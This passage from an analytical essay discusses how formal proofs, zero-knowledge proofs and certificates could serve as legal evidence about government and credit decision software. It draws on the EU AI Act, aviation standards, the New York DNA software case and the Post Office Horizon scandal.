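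The Austrian dispute also involved a trade secret. The court held that a company claiming one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company could offer a zero-knowledge proof as a compromise, but under this ruling it would still have to give the information to the authority or court.

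### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness.

The Act probably does not cover the invented benefit calculator, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. An averaging program like Robodebt's would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason, although the boundary is not sharp. The European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list "symbolic AI and expert systems" among the technologies that an assessment body may apply to examine. The network that scores emergency loans is much more clearly covered, because it learned its rule from data.

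Four of the duties matter most here:

| Article | Duty | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | A guarantee against one particular failure, such as a loan above the legal cap |
| 11, documentation | Describe the system's design and testing before release | The specification, the proof and its assumptions |
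| 12, logging | Record events automatically throughout the system's life | Commitments, which reveal later changes to the record |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Stable results for particular applicants, but little about accuracy |

None of these articles requires a formal proof. The accuracy provision, given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level" and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Practical guidance concentrates on tests and paperwork. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and robustness test reports. In *EU AI Act Amendments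 Enter into Force*, the law firm Steptoe advises companies to set up governance, documentation, testing and monitoring.

The logging duty is also limited. *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record, for example, when each use began and ended and who verified the results. Logs from a loan system must help people identify risks and monitor its operation, but the article does not expressly require them to contain every input and result or to be protected from alteration by the operator.

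Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU lists in its official journal, could give proofs more formal recognition. Under the Act, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for these systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. A supplier can include a proof in its documentation to try to persuade the regulator, but no harmonised standard yet gives the supplier credit for it.

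The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but any high-risk system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A European benefits agency that already scores loan applications with a neural network could therefore have more than three years left to comply.

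Article 86 of the Act also gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so this right can apply even when an official made the final choice. The EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so people probably cannot rely on this right before December 2027.

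### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Aviation already has rules for counting proofs as evidence. Makers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, which contains 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. A supplement from 2011, DO-333, allows formal methods to meet some of these objectives in place of reviews or tests. To claim this credit, the maker has to do several things:

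1. Write the requirements as a formal specification.
2. Show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
3. State and justify every assumption.
4. Provide evidence that the proof tool works, unless someone checks its output in another way.
5. Replace the information that the omitted tests would have provided.

A proof can miss code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the benefit program contains a line that copies one claimant's file to another folder. The copying does not affect the payment, so a proof that b = pay(x) could still succeed. Ordinary tests would probably never run that line, so a report on which lines they had run would draw attention to it. A maker that replaces the tests with a proof must find another way to detect such code, and must also show that the requirements are complete.

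The maker still has to run some tests on the real hardware. Even before DO-333 appeared, Airbus used proofs instead of tests of individual modules for some software on the A380.

This credit applies only to showing that the software meets its requirements, and engineers have to check the requirements separately. The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 broadly did what its designers had specified, but they had allowed it to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor.

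Under a similar scheme, a benefits regulator could accept a proof of the formula module in place of tests of that module, but still require worked cases from a lawyer, comparisons with payslips and a test of the complete system.

### When the software is a trade secret

Secrecy can prevent a court from examining software at all. Bamberger and colleagues describe the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner developed to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. The office began using it in criminal cases in 2011, after a state commission had approved it. The office called the program proprietary and refused to give defence lawyers the source code or let their experts test a working copy.

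In 2016 a federal judge found no legitimate reason for the secrecy and ordered the office to disclose the code under a protective order. A defence expert then found a function that discarded some of the data in certain circumstances without alerting the user. He argued that someone must have added it after the tests and approval that the courts had relied on. The discovery cast doubt on potentially thousands of cases.

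Bamberger and his co-authors see no good reason for keeping that program secret. But for a similar program with a genuine need for secrecy, they propose the following procedure:

1. The regulator writes a document that specifies the approved algorithm, and signs it digitally.
2. The prosecution presents the program's result, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the algorithm in a signed document produces this result from the DNA data in the case.
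3. The court and the defendant check the proof with their own software.

If someone had changed the program after approval in a way that altered the result, the prosecution could not have produced a valid proof. The defence would have learned of the problem in the first affected case instead of five years later.

The procedure does not catch a fault that was already in the approved version. Programs of this kind estimate how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the defendant contributed to the sample than if he did not. Suppose three places on the genome give ratios of 100, 50 and 0.01. Their product is 50, which is fairly weak evidence. If the approved algorithm discards the third place, the result is 5,000. The zero-knowledge proof would still be valid, even though the jury would hear a number 100 times too large.

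The defence must therefore be able to see and challenge the specification. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that people may question whether an algorithm is valid and appropriate, as well as whether the prosecution used the approved one. They also warn that disclosing less may prevent unexpected discoveries. The hidden function was one such discovery, which the expert made by reading the code. When someone's liberty is at stake, giving a defence expert the code under a protective order seems better than giving the defence only a proof.

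Their proposal works better where the criteria can be public. In 2013 a US Treasury inspector general reported that tax officials had used terms such as "tea party" to select organisations for extra scrutiny. Under the proposal, a review board would publish its procedure for certifying selection programs, and each audit would come with a zero-knowledge proof that a certified program had selected the taxpayer. Taxpayers could then dispute the criteria without seeing the program. They would need to examine the criteria closely, because a program could avoid a list of banned words and still use proxies for them.

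### Building in the evidence from the start

A court can only examine evidence that somebody has kept. In *Trust But Verify* (2017), Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll argue that people who demand transparency often do so too late and misjudge what disclosure can achieve. They want the law to encourage systems designed to be evaluated. Their examples include the software in cars and voting machines.

If a claimant disputes a payment from three years ago, the agency needs the program it was using then, the specification in force, the income figures it received and the commitments it published. It can easily save all this when it makes the payment, but may be unable to reconstruct it later.

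This argument is convincing, but designers can only plan for the questions they foresee. Nobody thought to ask the New York office for a proof that its program never discarded data. An agency should therefore keep the source code, the original data and the proofs, so that later investigators can ask new questions. Desai and Kroll also favour legal protection for whistleblowers, which would help with problems no proof can reveal, such as officials ignoring their own lawyers' advice that a rule is unlawful.

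### The risk that "verified" ends scrutiny

New York's courts admitted the DNA program's results partly because the state commission had approved the program, and that approval helped shield it from examination. Calling software "verified" could do the same, especially when the judge cannot assess the proof.

The British Post Office scandal shows the harm such confidence can do. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. For most of that period, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Defendants had little chance of producing such evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier controlled the records.

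A certificate could make this kind of presumption harder to challenge. But courts may trust computers without any certificate, and a good certificate at least gives the defence a list of assumptions to challenge. Courts should presume no more than the certificate states. If it covers only the formula module, the court should presume that module is correct, and the agency should still have to show that the income figure was right.

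Bamberger and colleagues describe a related problem they call stickiness. Committing to a procedure in advance stops an agency from quietly tampering with it, but also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. They suggest designing procedures that raise an alert when something unexpected happens and let people revisit the commitment. For the benefits agency, a sudden rise in successful appeals would be a good reason to reopen the specification, even if every proof still passes.

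### What a certificate should state

A useful certificate for the benefit program could fit on one page.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property in plain words | The formula pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less half of any income above 200, and never less than zero. Someone who earned 600 gets 300 |
| Assumptions | The income figure is correct and covers one fortnight. The compiler and processor work properly |
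| Exact version | The hashes of the specification, source code and compiled program, and the dates on which this version was in force |
| Checker | The proof tool and its version, who ran it and when, and how an outsider can repeat the check |
| Approval of the specification | The responsible official, the section of the statute, and the decisions on open points such as rounding |
| How to contest it | Where to dispute the income, the reading of the law or the program used, and when a named official must reply |

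A lawyer should compare the plain wording with the formal statement, because a mismatch between them is how a certificate could most easily mislead. If the agency has proved only that payments lie between 0 and 500 dollars, it must not write that the program "pays the correct benefit".

Listing the assumptions would have exposed the error in the averaging program. To certify that n × pay(Y/26) gives the benefit in the statute, the agency would have had to assume something extra, for example that the claimant earned the same amount every fortnight. The woman who worked for only half the year could have seen at once that this was false in her case.

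The exact version matters because people disagree about which changes require a new approval. The New York commission had not defined precisely what it was approving, so employees could decide whether a change was important enough to report. Bamberger and colleagues explain that a regulator can choose how strict to be. If it approves one compiled file, even moving the program to a different type of computer requires a new approval. If it approves a description in a high-level programming language, the agency can make such changes without a new approval, but the certificate is weaker evidence about the file that ran.

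The right to contest a decision has to include the right to contest the specification. A complaints form that only let claimants correct their income would have been useless to the woman with the 5,200-dollar debt, because the agency had her annual income right. She needs to be able to object that the statute refers to fortnights, and someone with the authority to change the specification needs to consider her objection. If she is right, that person should also reopen every other case in which the agency used the same formula.
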